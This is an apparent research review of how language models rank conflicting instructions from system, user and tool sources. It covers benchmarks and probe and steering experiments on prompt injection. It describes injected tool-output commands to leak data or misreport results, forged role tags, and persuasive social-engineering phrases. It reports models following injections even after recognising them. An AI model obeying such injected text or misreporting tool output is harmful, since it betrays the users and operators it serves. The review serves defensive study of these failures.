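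Resistance also depended heavily on what the injected text asked for. On average, models resisted 94% of the time when it asked them to close other customers' support tickets, but only 46% when it asked them to answer in a different language and 45% when it asked them to misreport what the tool had returned. If an average model from this group received the neighbour's garden-party email, a request to reply in capitals would be more likely to succeed than a request to leak another customer's details.

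The pattern suggests that models have learned to refuse particular kinds of action, such as leaking data, but apply the general rule that tool output has no authority less reliably. If they followed that rule consistently, the content of the request should make little difference. McCauley and colleagues chose mostly harmless requests to keep safety training from affecting the results, but they concede that some of the actions may overlap with what companies train their models to refuse.

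Reasoning before answering usually helped models resist injected requests. GPT-5.4 resisted 43% of injected formatting requests with reasoning turned off, 74% at the low setting and 88% at medium. But the benefit did not extend to every model and type of request. Grok 4.20's reasoning version resisted 53% of injected formatting requests, compared with 4% for the version without reasoning, but it resisted only 47% of injected requests for data, compared with 88%.

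Models could get a high score by refusing to do anything after reading suspicious text. To check for this, the researchers examined 10,000 of the successful responses to conflicts in tool output and found that 79% fully completed the user's task and another 17% substantially completed it.

### Are formatting conflicts a fair test?

Format often matters to developers, even though nobody is harmed when a blog post has four sentences instead of ten. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) points out that developers ask for formats such as JSON so that other software can read the response, and a friendly paragraph instead can break that software. *OctoBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, drew its system-prompt rules from those that agents are known to break in practice, and rules about language and output structure are among the most common.

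Trivial instructions, such as writing in French or in lowercase letters, are useful in an experiment on authority because safety training does not teach models to refuse them. If a model rejects a user's request for French, the most likely reason is therefore the system message.

The drawback is that formatting results may not carry over to more serious rules, and IH-Benchmark suggests that for individual models they often don't. Averaged over all 32 configurations, models followed the system's formatting rules and its disclosure rules over conflicting user instructions about equally often. But the reasoning version of Grok 4.20 scored 98% on format and 69% on disclosure, while GPT-4o scored 80% and 96%. In IHEval, GPT-4o followed the system's format in about half of the conflicts, yet it resisted 91% of hijacks and 97% of extraction attempts in tasks modelled on Tensor Trust.

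A more serious objection is that the user may have been entitled to decide, since OpenAI asks models to respect the spirit of a higher-ranked instruction as well as its letter. A system message that allows only English leaves little room for interpretation, but one that requires "at least 300 words" without giving a reason could be setting a default for users who express no preference.

Entitlement could even explain a negative System Authority Delta. A model that treats the system message as a default should follow the user's explicit request almost every time. If both instructions come from the same user, neither is a default, and the model may sometimes follow the first. On this reading, the "anti-hierarchy" models would be ranking the sources by a different rule from the experimenters', and that rule is defensible when the instructions conflict only over style.

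Some evidence supports this explanation. When McCauley and colleagues reworded the system's rules to reject attempts to override them, average compliance with the rules when users contradicted them rose from 78% to 93%. Part of that rise could come from the sterner tone, but the new wording also removed any doubt about whether users could change the rules.

A user's right to choose the language or format of a reply cannot excuse the failures with tool output, because an email or web page has no such right. Models resisted instructions in tool output least when those instructions concerned format. This right also doesn't explain the Llama models' results on IHEval's password tasks, since a developer who sets a password would not want users to decide for themselves whether they get access. Zhang and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B resisted only 24% of hijacks and 25% of extraction attempts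 in these tasks.

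## Does the model go by order, by role tag or by what a text says about itself?

It depends on the model. In 2026 experiments on models with downloadable weights, Alibaba's Qwen 3 models went mostly by order, while OpenAI's gpt-oss models gave extra weight to the developer's message. A text's claims about itself can also matter a great deal, but the same kind of claim had a strong effect in one experiment and almost none in another.

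### Three explanations for one result

Suppose the translation assistant keeps translating after its user asks for a poem. It may have followed the developer's instruction because the instruction came first in the context, carried the system tag, or read like a policy. An ordinary system prompt has all three features, so a test in which the system prompt and the user conflict can't show which of them the model responded to.

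Which cue a model goes by matters for security. Only the application can set role tags, so a model that goes by the tag is hard for an outsider to mislead. A model that goes by order may give more weight to the latest text, which in an agent is often a web page or a tool result. Anyone who can write a convincing sentence can mislead a model that goes by what a text says about itself.

### Five sources and one field name

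*Position, Role or Label?* describes WhoWins, a benchmark from October 2026 that keeps the wording of each instruction fixed and changes only how the instruction reaches the model. It has 1,080 scenarios, each with a task and up to five instructions that no single reply can satisfy together. In four sets of 240 scenarios, the model must choose which tool to call first, where to write a file, what format to use, or in what order to take three steps. In the other 120, it has only two options, to carry out a restricted action or not.

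The researchers made the options arbitrary so that the choice would depend on the source of the instruction and not on the merits of the options. In one scenario, the options are five folders named only by the letters a to e. Claude Opus 5 wrote the scenarios, the researchers reviewed every batch, and a program scored all the replies.

In one trial, the model has to write the data that a web service returns about accounts, and five sources disagree about how to name the fields:

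| Source | Role | Requested style | What a field would look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's policy | System | camelCase | accountNumber |
| Repository configuration | System (same message) | PascalCase | AccountNumber |
| User | User | kebab-case | account-number |
| Result from a configuration tool | Tool | SCREAMING_SNAKE_CASE | ACCOUNT_NUMBER |
| Note saved from an earlier session | User | snake_case | account_number |

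The sources came in this order, with the task between the tool result and the saved note. Under the instruction hierarchy, one of the two lines in the system message should have taken priority. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning turned off, called the configuration tool again and then wrote the fields in SCREAMING_SNAKE_CASE, as the tool had instructed. But the second call returned the same instruction, which made it the latest text in the context. A single trial can't show whether the model followed the instruction because it came from the tool or because it came last.

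The researchers therefore set two, three or five sources against each other, gave each source each option equally often, and also tested every instruction on its own. They tested 14 models: five from the Qwen 3 family, seven from Qwen 3.5 and two from gpt-oss. The Qwen models ran with reasoning off and on, while gpt-oss always reasons, so there were 26 configurations. Together they produced 1,887,356 scored replies.

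Most of the percentages are shares of decided replies, meaning those that followed exactly one source. This makes gpt-oss look better than it would if all replies were counted, because it took no action in 18% to 23% of its replies, usually asking for missing content instead.

### Order within a message and between messages

To measure the effect of order, the researchers paired a line from the user with a conflicting saved note. They put the two either in the message that contained the task or in separate messages, and tried both orders. Within one message, 72% to 95% of decided replies followed whichever line came first, depending on the configuration. With separate messages, that share was 23% to 63%, a drop of 20 to 61 percentage points.

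The scoring may explain part of the first line's advantage. In the tool and file tasks, the program counts only the first call or the first file written, so a model that obeyed both instructions in turn would count as following the first. But the scoring was the same in both layouts, so it doesn't explain why splitting the lines into two messages made such a difference.

This result makes the System Authority Delta harder to interpret, because Balp-Straffon and colleagues calculated it by comparing conflicts split across two messages with a control in a single message. If a model ignored role tags but reacted to message boundaries as the WhoWins models did, it would follow the first instruction less often when the instructions were in separate messages, and its delta would be negative. This may partly explain the negative deltas for Qwen2.5 and Llama. Gemma 3 27B has no separate system role,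 and its near-zero delta fits this explanation.

The families differed more when the conflicting lines came in separate messages. The first row of the next table covers conflicts among the user, the tool result and the saved note, in both orders. The second covers conflicts in which a line in the system message came first and one of those three sources came later. (On gpt-oss, the operator's text goes in a developer message, because OpenAI reserves the system message for the format's own settings.)

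| How often the earlier line won | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3.5 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier line from the user, tool or saved note | 11–31% | 19–40% | 42–49% |
| Earlier line from the operator or repository | 6–17% | 12–42% | 63–76% |

Qwen 3 followed an early line even less often when it was in the system message, while gpt-oss followed it much more often there. The larger gpt-oss model followed the operator's line in 76% of decided replies. The Qwen 3.5 model of similar size did so in 35% with reasoning off and 37% with reasoning on.

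Counting every usable reply narrows that gap to 51% for the larger gpt-oss model against 30% and 31%. The smaller gpt-oss model falls from 63% to 35%, because it usually favoured the operator when it acted but often didn't act. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank system messages above developer messages, and both above user messages, which probably explains much of the difference. But the two companies' models also use different chat formats, and there are only two gpt-oss models.

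The position of the task also mattered. On Qwen 3, the later line's advantage shrank by 17 to 29 points when both lines came before the task. These models may have treated a line that came after the task as a correction to it, rather than simply following the most recent text.

Some of the user's advantage over tool results comes from a general tendency not to act on tool output, rather than from a ranking the models apply when two sources disagree. When the two conflicted, the models followed the user's line in 53% to 79% of cases, with both orders combined. But they also carried out a user's line more often than the same line from a tool when nothing opposed it, by up to 25 percentage points. A hierarchy would also require models to ignore instructions in tool output, but in these trials the tendency to do so was far too weak to protect anyone.

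### What the system role adds

In another experiment, the researchers kept the operator's words and position the same and changed only the role. They sent the policy in either the real system message or a user message, under the same line of text naming it as the operator's policy or the repository's configuration. They tested each role with the policy before the opposing line and after it. They could not run one of these four layouts on Qwen 3.5, because its software rejects a system message that doesn't come first.

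The table shows how many points the policy gained or lost from being in the real system or developer message when it came first.

| Task | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3.5 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling a tool or writing a file | −49 to −6 | −30 to −9 | −14 to −11 |
| Output format | −4 to +3 | −4 to +13 | +11 to +14 |
| Ordering steps or refusing an action | −29 to 0 | −27 to 0 | +19 to +26 |

In tool and file-writing tasks, the models were less likely to follow the policy when it was in the system prompt than when it was in a labelled user message, in all 26 configurations.

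The placement of tool descriptions might explain this without any appeal to authority. All three families' software writes the descriptions of the available tools into the system or developer part of the context, so a policy in the real system message sits beside them and a policy in a user message comes after them. This explanation fits the format tasks, which offered no task tools and on which no configuration showed a clear loss. However, gpt-oss gained on the ordering and refusal tasks, which did offer tools, so placement can't be the full explanation unless it matters only for some kinds of tool use.

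When the policy came last, gpt-oss followed it in 88% of decided replies if it was in a developer message, and in 54% to 63% if it was labelled text in a user message. The words and the position were the same in both cases, so this is the clearest sign in the data that a role tag itself can affect whether the model follows an instruction.

These results bear on structural spoofing in PIAtlas, where forged tags are supposed to give text the same authority as real ones. In the Qwen models, a real system tag on an early policy gave that policy no advantage in most tasks, so if a forged tag did change their behaviour, it might have done so by making the text look like a new message or a newer instruction. The usual explanation, based on the tag's authority, is more plausible for gpt-oss.

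The models rarely told the user when two sources conflicted. At most 2.92% of decided replies in any configuration mentioned the conflict or hedged. The researchers searched the answers for fixed phrases and did not read the models' reasoning, so a model may have detected a conflict without mentioning it. Qwen replies that mentioned a conflict followed the earlier line more often than those that didn't, by 20 percentage points for Qwen 3 and 16 for Qwen 3.5. Detecting the conflict may have led the models to give the earlier instruction more weight, but the comparison can't establish this because it is between different sets of replies.

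### Why pairs cannot settle a conflict among three sources

Agents often face more than two conflicting instructions. It would be convenient if researchers could test every pair of sources and work out the rest. Luce's choice axiom, which the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed as a theory of individual choice, would allow this. It holds that the odds between two options stay the same whatever other options are available. If each source $i$ has a strength $v_i$, the probability that it wins in a set $S$ is

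$$P(i \mid S) = \frac{v_i}{\sum_{j \in S} v_j}$$

Suppose the model follows the operator over the tool result 70% of the time, does the same for the user, and follows the operator and the user half the time each when they conflict with each other. The relative strengths are then 7 for the operator, 7 for the user and 3 for the tool result. The axiom predicts that when all three conflict, the model will follow the operator and the user about 41% of the time each (7/17) and the tool result about 18% of the time (3/17).

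But a model can produce those same pairwise results without obeying the axiom. *Position, Role or Label?* gives an example with two imaginary models. Each model draws a ranking of the three sources at random for every reply and follows the highest-ranked source present:

| Ranking, highest first | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Operator, user, tool | 50% | 20% |
| User, operator, tool | 20% | 50% |
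| Tool, user, operator | 30% | – |
| Tool, operator, user | – | 30% |

In both models, the operator beats the user half the time, and the operator and the user each beat the tool result 70% of the time. When all three conflict, the operator wins 50% of the time in the first model and 20% in the second. The tool result wins 30% of the time in both, whereas the axiom predicts 18%. More pairwise tests would not distinguish the two models, because they give identical results on every pair.

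*Position, Role or Label?* reports how well several simple forecasts, fitted to conflicts between two sources, predicted the results of conflicts among three and five. One forecast used only the order of the conflicting lines. Scores run from 0%, for a blind guess, to 100%, for the accuracy available from the observed results for each set of sources in each order. The order-only forecast scored 50% to 62% on Qwen 3, 5% to 50% on Qwen 3.5, and 1% to 27% on gpt-oss.

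Adding the position of the task improved the forecasts in all 26 configurations. Then adding a strength for each source, as in Luce's formula, improved them further for both gpt-oss models and 10 of 14 Qwen 3.5 configurations, but for only 3 of 10 Qwen 3 configurations. So for most Qwen 3 configurations, the source of an instruction didn't improve the forecasts once they included its position.

Even predictions based on the observed frequencies were right about the winner of a larger conflict in only 44% to 70% of replies. A model that followed a strict ranking of sources would be far more predictable. For these models, a single ranking leaves out much of what decides the outcome.

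### A CEO, an intern and a scientific journal

WhoWins gives little evidence about the effect of a label on its own, because the policy kept its label in every layout of the experiment on roles. To measure how a text's description of itself affects the model, researchers have to vary that description.

In a further experiment in *Control Illusion*, Geng and colleagues put two conflicting constraints, such as answering in English and answering in French, into one user message and attributed them to different people or publications. They tested authority with a CEO against an intern, expertise with a paper in *Nature* against a personal blog, and consensus with a majority, such as 90% of surveyed experts, against a minority. They swapped both the order of the constraints and which one had the stronger backing.

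The table gives the priority adherence ratio, which counts only replies that satisfied exactly one constraint. The first column shows how often those replies followed the system message over the user, and the other columns show how often they followed the constraint with the stronger backing.

| Model | System over user | Authority | Expertise | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14% | 54% | 57% | 66% |
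| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24% | 32% | 37% | 62% |
| GPT-4o mini | 48% | 70% | 73% | 78% |

Geng and colleagues conclude that these models responded more reliably to social standing than to system and user roles. They suggest this is because models first learn social hierarchies from a huge amount of human writing and learn about system messages only later in training. The experiment didn't test that explanation.

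The comparison also overstates the effect of social standing. A model that ignored the attributions would score about 50%, because the experimenters swapped them. Qwen's 54% for authority is therefore a small effect, and Claude's 32% means it followed the intern more often than the CEO. The system-over-user trials also differed by putting the instructions in separate messages, with the system's first. WhoWins found that early instructions often lose in that arrangement, so part of the apparent gain from social standing could come from putting both constraints in one message.

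GPT-4o mini's results are harder to dismiss, as are the results for consensus, which exceeded 60% in all three models. But even with consensus, Claude followed the majority 86% of the time in one order and 38% in the other. Geng and colleagues found much smaller order effects for most other combinations.

PIAtlas classifies all three attributions as social engineering. The results show that claims in prose can affect which of two instructions with the same tag a model follows. But neither instruction outranked the other, so the results can't show whether a claim in an email would override a developer's instruction in a system message.

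### Notes from a "verified source"

A claim of authority can also change a model's answers to factual questions. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) asked eight models trivia questions and added a note attributing a particular wrong answer to a verified source. Seven of the models switched to that answer on 45% to 88% of the questions they had answered correctly without the note.

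The researchers then compared this note with a message from a user who claimed to be an expert and was "pretty sure" of the same wrong answer. The last two columns show how much each raised the share of wrong answers on the same 1,024 questions.

| Model | Correct answers changed by the note | Rise after the "verified source" | Rise after the user's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 65% | 79 points | 21 points |
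| Gemma-4-26B | 63% | 78 points | 15 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 35 points | −3 points |
| Grok-4.20 | 88% | 80 points | 1 point |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 1% | 0 points | −1 point |

GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20 almost entirely ignored the user's claim to expertise but often accepted the word of an unnamed source. Neither claim came with evidence, so the difference came from how the prompt described the speaker. However, Qwen3.5-27B and the two versions of the open model OLMo reacted more similarly to the source and the user. Gemini-3.1-Pro barely reacted to either, although the researchers could score only about 77% of its replies.

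To check whether any note naming an answer would have been persuasive, Kumar and Chopra kept the wrong answer fixed and varied how authoritative the note sounded. In all five open-weight models, a hedged suggestion changed the fewest answers and the "verified source" wording changed the most, though the two wordings in between did not always rank in order of authority.

They also looked for the difference inside the open-weight models. They compared each model's activations, the internal values it computes for a text, with and without the source's endorsement, and then with and without the user's. This gave them a pattern for each kind of endorsement, which they subtracted from the activations while the model ran. In Qwen3.5, GPT-OSS and OLMo-3.1, subtracting the source pattern reduced agreement with a wrong source by 64 to 78 points. Subtracting the user pattern reduced that agreement by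 at most 11 points, but it reduced agreement with a wrong user by 16 to 42 points.

The effects of these patterns were not fully separate. In OLMo-3.1, subtracting the source pattern reduced agreement with the user by 37 points, about as much as subtracting the user pattern did. In OLMo-2, a pattern for the model's general assistant persona affected agreement with the source as much as the source pattern did. Kumar and Chopra left OLMo-2 out of their conclusion.

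In a second intervention, the researchers isolated the difference between the source and user patterns. Shifting the activations from "source" towards "user", with the prompt unchanged, removed 55% to 61% of the gap in agreement between the two. These three models therefore seem to represent who vouched for a claim partly independently of the claim itself.

PIAtlas separates forged tags from claims made in prose. In Kumar and Chopra's experiment, ordinary prose changed an internal signal about who was speaking, and that signal affected the answer. A prose claim might therefore have some of the effects that PIAtlas attributes to tags, although the experiment didn't test forged tags for comparison.

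They also tested facts rather than instructions. A model can rank its instructions correctly and still be misled about the facts. For example, an assistant might refuse an email's request to forward the inbox but accept the email's false statement that the owner has already approved a transfer. Training models to ignore sources wouldn't be sensible either, since retrieved documents often correct a model's mistakes.

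### A few words before an instruction

In *Measuring Pragmatic Influence in LLM Instructions*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) isolated short social cues from the instructions they accompany. They wrote 400 phrases of 3 to 19 words, such as appeals to urgency or claims of seniority, and sorted them into 13 strategies. They also wrote 50 pairs of harmless but contradictory instructions. In one pair, the first instruction asks for a paragraph arguing that remote work improves productivity, and the second asks for one arguing that it reduces productivity, each without mentioning the other view.

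The researchers put both instructions in a single user message, with the phrase before the second one, and tried each pair in both orders. A language model labeled each reply as following the first instruction, the second, both or neither, and its labels matched the researchers' own on all 200 replies they checked.

With no added phrase, the five open-weight models usually tried to follow both instructions. They followed only the second in 2% to 10% of trials, so there was plenty of room for a phrase to make a difference. WhoWins found that models strongly favored the first line in a single message, but its percentages exclude replies that gave two answers, and its tasks made it harder to follow both instructions.

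The control condition replaced the phrase with meaningless filler text, much as Toyer and colleagues used a bicycle review. The table compares the filler with some of the strategies. The averages weight each model equally, and the matches to PIAtlas classes are an interpretation.

| Text before the second instruction | Closest PIAtlas class | Followed only the second: average | Range across models |
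|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4% | 2–10% |
| Meaningless filler | – | 26% | 12–42% |
| Appeal to return a favour | Social engineering | 63% | 42–80% |
| Claim to have authority over the model | Social engineering | 62% | 34–80% |
| Direct order to give priority | Instruction manipulation | 57% | 28–75% |
| Distress or urgency | Social engineering | 52% | 24–70% |
| Fictional role-play | Scenario framing | 47% | 32–64% |
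| Claim that others agree or comply | Social engineering | 26% | 14–46% |
| Hypothetical situation | Scenario framing | 25% | 16–38% |

Across all 400 phrases, the models followed only the second instruction 47% of the time on average. Filler alone raised the rate from 4% to 26%, so about half of the total increase did not depend on what the phrases meant. Without the filler control, an experimenter would have credited the whole increase to persuasion. On average, claims of consensus and hypothetical situations raised the rate no more than filler did.

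The five models largely agreed on which strategies were strongest. Kendall's coefficient of concordance, which is 1 when all rankings are identical and near 0 when they show no agreement, was 0.84. Mistral-7B, the smallest model, matched the shared ranking least closely. The agreement suggests that these models respond to social language in some similar way, but all five had similar kinds of training, and the researchers did not test why the response arose.

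The wording within a strategy also mattered. The ten most effective phrases led the models to follow only the second instruction in 74% to 85% of trials, while the ten least effective did so in less than 11%. A strategy's average success rate can therefore be a poor predictor of how well a particular phrase works.

Consensus had the strongest effect of the three attributions in *Control Illusion* but was near the bottom in *Measuring Pragmatic Influence*. The experiments used different models and different kinds of consensus claim. In *Control Illusion*, the claim was that most experts supported one constraint and a minority supported its rival, which gives the model a reason to choose one side. In *Measuring Pragmatic Influence*, the claim might be that other AI assistants had managed the task, with no description of the support for the competing instruction. That mostly gives the model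 a reason to believe the task is possible. A taxonomy that files both under "social proof" groups texts that a model may have good reason to treat differently.

WhoWins also tests real agreement, using some trials in which several sources asked for the same option and a smaller group asked for another. The larger group won 66% to 75% of decided replies, within seven percentage points of the prediction from adding up each source's separate chances. Agreement helped about as much as having more instructions on one side would, with little sign that the models gave a majority any extra weight.

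### Short conflicts and realistic text

Most of these instructions were a single line, and nothing around them gave the model a reason to prefer one over another. To test whether this mattered, WhoWins placed the instructions from 50 tool and file-writing scenarios inside longer texts, including an operator prompt of about 200 words, a user's request, a project document and a page of saved notes.

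When the operator's line came first, the smaller gpt-oss model followed it in 76% of decided replies if the lines stood alone, but in only 46% if they appeared in realistic text. The larger model's rate fell from 85% to 70%. The rate for the largest Qwen 3.5 model, with reasoning off, fell from 47% to 15%, but several other Qwen configurations followed the operator more often in realistic text. Length alone can't explain the operator's losses. A policy may be easier to overlook in the middle of a long prompt than on its own, but the opposing instructions were buried too.

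The choice of models is another reason not to apply the exact percentages from short conflicts to real products. In the three experiments on conflicting instructions, the only commercial models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini, both from 2024. Kumar and Chopra tested newer ones, but only on factual questions. Commercial services can also add system prompts and input handling that outside researchers cannot see, which makes it hard to vary only the order, the role or the wording.

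## What do the model's internal states show about conflicts between sources?

Models' internal states suggest that they fail in two ways. Sometimes a model represents outside text as the user's because the text sounds like a user. At other times, a model detects that a tool result contains an injection but follows the injection anyway.

Either failure would lead the translation assistant to write the neighbour's poem, so researchers can't tell the two apart from behaviour alone. They have therefore looked for signs of each in the models' internal states.

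### How a role probe works

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, each of which produces activations for every token. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property of the text from these activations. Ye and colleagues trained probes to predict a token's role.

To train the probe, the researchers took 250 passages of ordinary web text and wrapped each one in five kinds of tag: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. They added random filler where necessary to keep the passages at matching positions. The five copies of each passage had the same words, so the probe could learn only what the tag did to the activations. In real conversations, text inside user tags also sounds like a user, so a probe trained on them could learn to recognise requests without learning anything about tags.

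For a token $t$ with activations $h_t$, the probe estimates the probability of each role. Ye and colleagues use "CoTness" for the probability that a token belongs to the model's own reasoning, or chain of thought:

$$\mathrm{CoTness}(t) = P(\text{reasoning} \mid h_t)$$

*A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) uses probes to estimate the probability that text is user, tool or system text, and calls these probabilities Userness, Toolness and Systemness. The researchers kept a probe only if it also identified roles in real conversations, which were absent from its training data. Probes could not meet this standard for every role in every model. All the models tested clearly separated user text from assistant text, but fewer had a clearly separate representation of reasoning.

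### When style and tag disagree

The first test ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on a short conversation about growing tomatoes. With the correct tags, the model's reasoning averaged 85% CoTness, while the user's messages and the model's final answers averaged 3% and 5%. The researchers then deleted every tag, and the reasoning still scored 83%. When they put the whole conversation inside user tags, the reasoning scored 85% CoTness and only 2% Userness.

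The probe had learned only the effect of tags, yet it responded to writing style, even when the tag contradicted it. Ye and colleagues infer that the model has a single internal feature for "my own reasoning" that both the tag and the style activate.

They next imitated an agent reading a web page that contains a user-like request. They put 200 real conversations inside tool tags and measured the parts that users had written:

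| Model | Userness in user tags | Userness in tool tags | Toolness in tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The move lowered Userness by 3 to 12 percentage points, so the tags had some effect. If the tags alone determined Userness, it would have dropped to about zero.

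However, a high Userness score may mean only that the text resembles what users write, not that the model treats it as coming from the user. The probe has to divide its probability among a few roles, so a request may score as user text because it fits the other roles less well. The true tag could also be readable in a part of the activations that these probes don't use. Whether the scores reflect authority depends on whether they predict what the model does.

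### Does measured confusion predict what the model does?

Ye and colleagues ran 1,000 trials in which an agent built on gpt-oss-20b had to summarise a web page. Each page contained an identically worded command to send out a private file, surrounded by one of 212 templates. Some templates described in prose where the command came from, some imitated the chat markers of other models, and some gave no sign of a role. The probe scored only the command itself.

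The agent obeyed the command in 2% of trials in the lowest band of Userness and 70% in the highest, and the rate rose almost steadily in between. The paper's own demonstration attack, which leading commercial models now mostly resist, followed a similar pattern. Its success rate rose from 9% in the lowest band of measured confusion to 90% in the highest.

Templates that claim to come from the user might simply work better for some unrelated reason. To check, the researchers fitted a model of the probability $p$ that the agent obeys:

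$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = -2.16 + 6.01\,U + 0.84\,D_{\text{user}} - 0.64\,D_{\text{tool}}$$

$U$ is the command's Userness, from 0 to 1. $D_{\text{user}}$ is 1 if the template declares the text to be the user's and 0 otherwise, and $D_{\text{tool}}$ is 1 if it declares the text to be a tool's and 0 otherwise. Userness helps predict obedience even when the declared role is the same, since an extra 0.1 of Userness then multiplies the odds of obedience by about 1.8.

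This is good evidence that the probe measures something relevant to obedience, but it doesn't show that Userness causes obedience. The researchers changed Userness by changing the surrounding text, which could also have affected obedience in other ways. They didn't change the activations directly while keeping the text fixed.

Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, tested an adapted role probe on two other models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. The probe measured how closely outside text resembled system text. They also tested methods that read other internal signals, using 2,000 attacks per model and 1,000 harmless prompts. The table gives the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

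| Internal signal | Qwen: successful attacks | Qwen: failed attacks | Gemma: successful attacks | Gemma: failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside text looks like system text | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Attention shifts away from the trusted task | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Prompt contains an injection | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.98 |

The role probe picked out successful attacks better than failed ones in both models. An injection detector was better at picking out the failed attacks, perhaps because a blatant injection is easy both to detect and to resist. Gupta and Tembey therefore distinguish a model's recognition of an attack from the attack's influence on its response.

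Of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma, 234 had been rewritten to add a claim that the embedded instruction had authority. That claim could have raised the probe's score, which makes the Gemma result harder to interpret. But only 53 of the 800 successful attacks on Qwen had been rewritten, and the gap in probe scores between successful and failed attacks was larger for Qwen, so the rewriting probably doesn't explain the overall pattern.

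### Position and the system role

Ye and colleagues also used their probes to study why system prompts lose priority. They removed the tags from 200 conversations, scrambled the order of the turns, and inserted a correctly tagged system prompt 100 tokens into the text. In gpt-oss-20b, the real system prompt averaged about 5% Systemness, while untagged text near the beginning approached 100%.

They conclude from the probe result that the model identifies system text mainly by its position. But *Position, Role or Label?* found that when a policy came last, gpt-oss models followed it far more often if it was in a developer message than if it was labelled text in a user message. The tag evidently affected behaviour even late in the context. Two differences between the experiments may matter. The probe experiment used a system message rather than a developer message, and it put the system prompt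 in the middle of scrambled conversation, which a model would rarely see in training. The probe result is still hard to accept as a complete account of how gpt-oss treats its operators.

The researchers also tested whether role scores could predict the outcome of ordinary conflicts between system and user. For 160 prompts from *Control Illusion*, they measured the ratio of Systemness to Userness before gpt-oss-20b began its reply, then checked whether it predicted which side the model would follow. The ratio had an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.59 for prompt length and 0.52 for a control with shuffled labels. How the model represents roles thus seems to have some bearing on these conflicts, but much of the outcome depends on something else.

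### Registering an injection and following it anyway

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, trained probes to detect whether the latest tool result contained an injection. They labelled each turn by whether an injection was present, regardless of whether the agent obeyed it. The probes used the activations from just before the agent began its next turn.

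The eight open-weight models ranged from 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. The probes' AUROC was between 0.93 and 0.98 on tasks, attacks and agent instructions that weren't in their training data. It was 0.977 for the largest model, Kimi-K3, so the signal isn't limited to small models. The signal was also present in two Qwen models before they were trained to act as assistants.

Even if a probe can detect an injection from the model's internal states, the model may not represent the text as unauthorised. The probe might be detecting a command in an odd place. The models' written reasoning is more direct evidence. Gupta and Tembey cite a result from Dong and colleagues, who examined 634 turns in which the probe had correctly flagged an injection to Qwen3-8B. In 47% of them, the model explicitly named the risk and then took an action that did nothing to guard against it. In another 31%,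 it didn't discuss the risk.

Dong and colleagues call this a gap between knowledge and action. They tried to close it by inserting a short passage of cautionary reasoning whenever the probe detected an injection. On a difficult set of tasks, the share of successful attacks on Qwen3-8B fell from 47.2% to 2.9%. The model could evidently resist most of the attacks that succeeded without the passage. But the passage described what to look for, so the result doesn't show that the model's internal signal alone would have been enough.

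### Reading which instruction will win

Balp-Straffon and colleagues also examined the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, the model that had followed the system instruction least often in their conflict trials. They checked whether activations at the last token before the reply indicated which side of the conflict the model would follow.

Their best probe identified the winner with a balanced accuracy of 0.97. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on trials the system won and the accuracy on trials the user won, so always guessing "user" would score 0.5. But much of the outcome was predictable without looking inside the model, because Llama tends to follow some instructions over others. A classifier given only the conflicting instructions, their wording and which side gave each one scored 0.80, so using the activations added 17 percentage points.

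The best results for two other models were 0.95 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.93 for gpt-oss-20b. These are less impressive because they came from tokens the models had already generated. Qwen's result came from the last token of its reply, by which point the model had already followed one instruction or the other.

The probes also failed to generalise across types of instruction. On Qwen2.5-7B, a probe trained on one category of conflict averaged 0.68 within that category and 0.50, which is chance, on the others. For gpt-oss-20b the figures were 0.65 and 0.56. Probes that had found a general signal that the system instruction was being followed should have transferred better. They may mostly be detecting features of particular instructions, such as whether a reply is going to be in JSON.

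### Steering the outcome

A probe shows only that information is present. To test whether it affects the reply, researchers can steer the model by adding a chosen direction $v$ to its activations $h$ while it writes:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Balp-Straffon and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B on four pairs of conflicting instructions: JSON or plain text, bulleted or numbered lists, past or present tense, and opening with "Hello" or "Greetings". They trained a probe on each pair and averaged the four resulting directions. Adding this average at layer 12, scaled by a factor $\alpha$, raised the system compliance rate from 0.132 to 0.530.

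They counted only coherent replies because incoherent ones could inflate the rate. Under one setting with a different direction, the apparent rate was 0.276, but 98% of the replies were repetitive loops. Some coherent replies were also wrongly counted as successes. When the system instruction was to use the present tense and the user instruction was to use the past, one steered reply avoided the past tense by using the future, and the checking program accepted it.

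The average also hides differences between the instruction pairs. For lists and greetings, steering made the model follow the system message whichever of the two instructions it contained. For the other two pairs, steering worked mainly when the instructions were assigned one way round. For example, it helped when the system message specified plain text and the user message specified JSON, but almost never when these were swapped. A steering direction that favoured plain text, regardless of authority, would produce the same result. The list and greeting results are therefore better evidence that steering can change which source the model follows.

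Steering with the direction that best separated the outcomes raised compliance only to 0.156 and introduced refusals and repetition. Probes trained with different methods found almost unrelated directions, even though each direction could separate the two outcomes. A probe's high accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the feature the probe reads.

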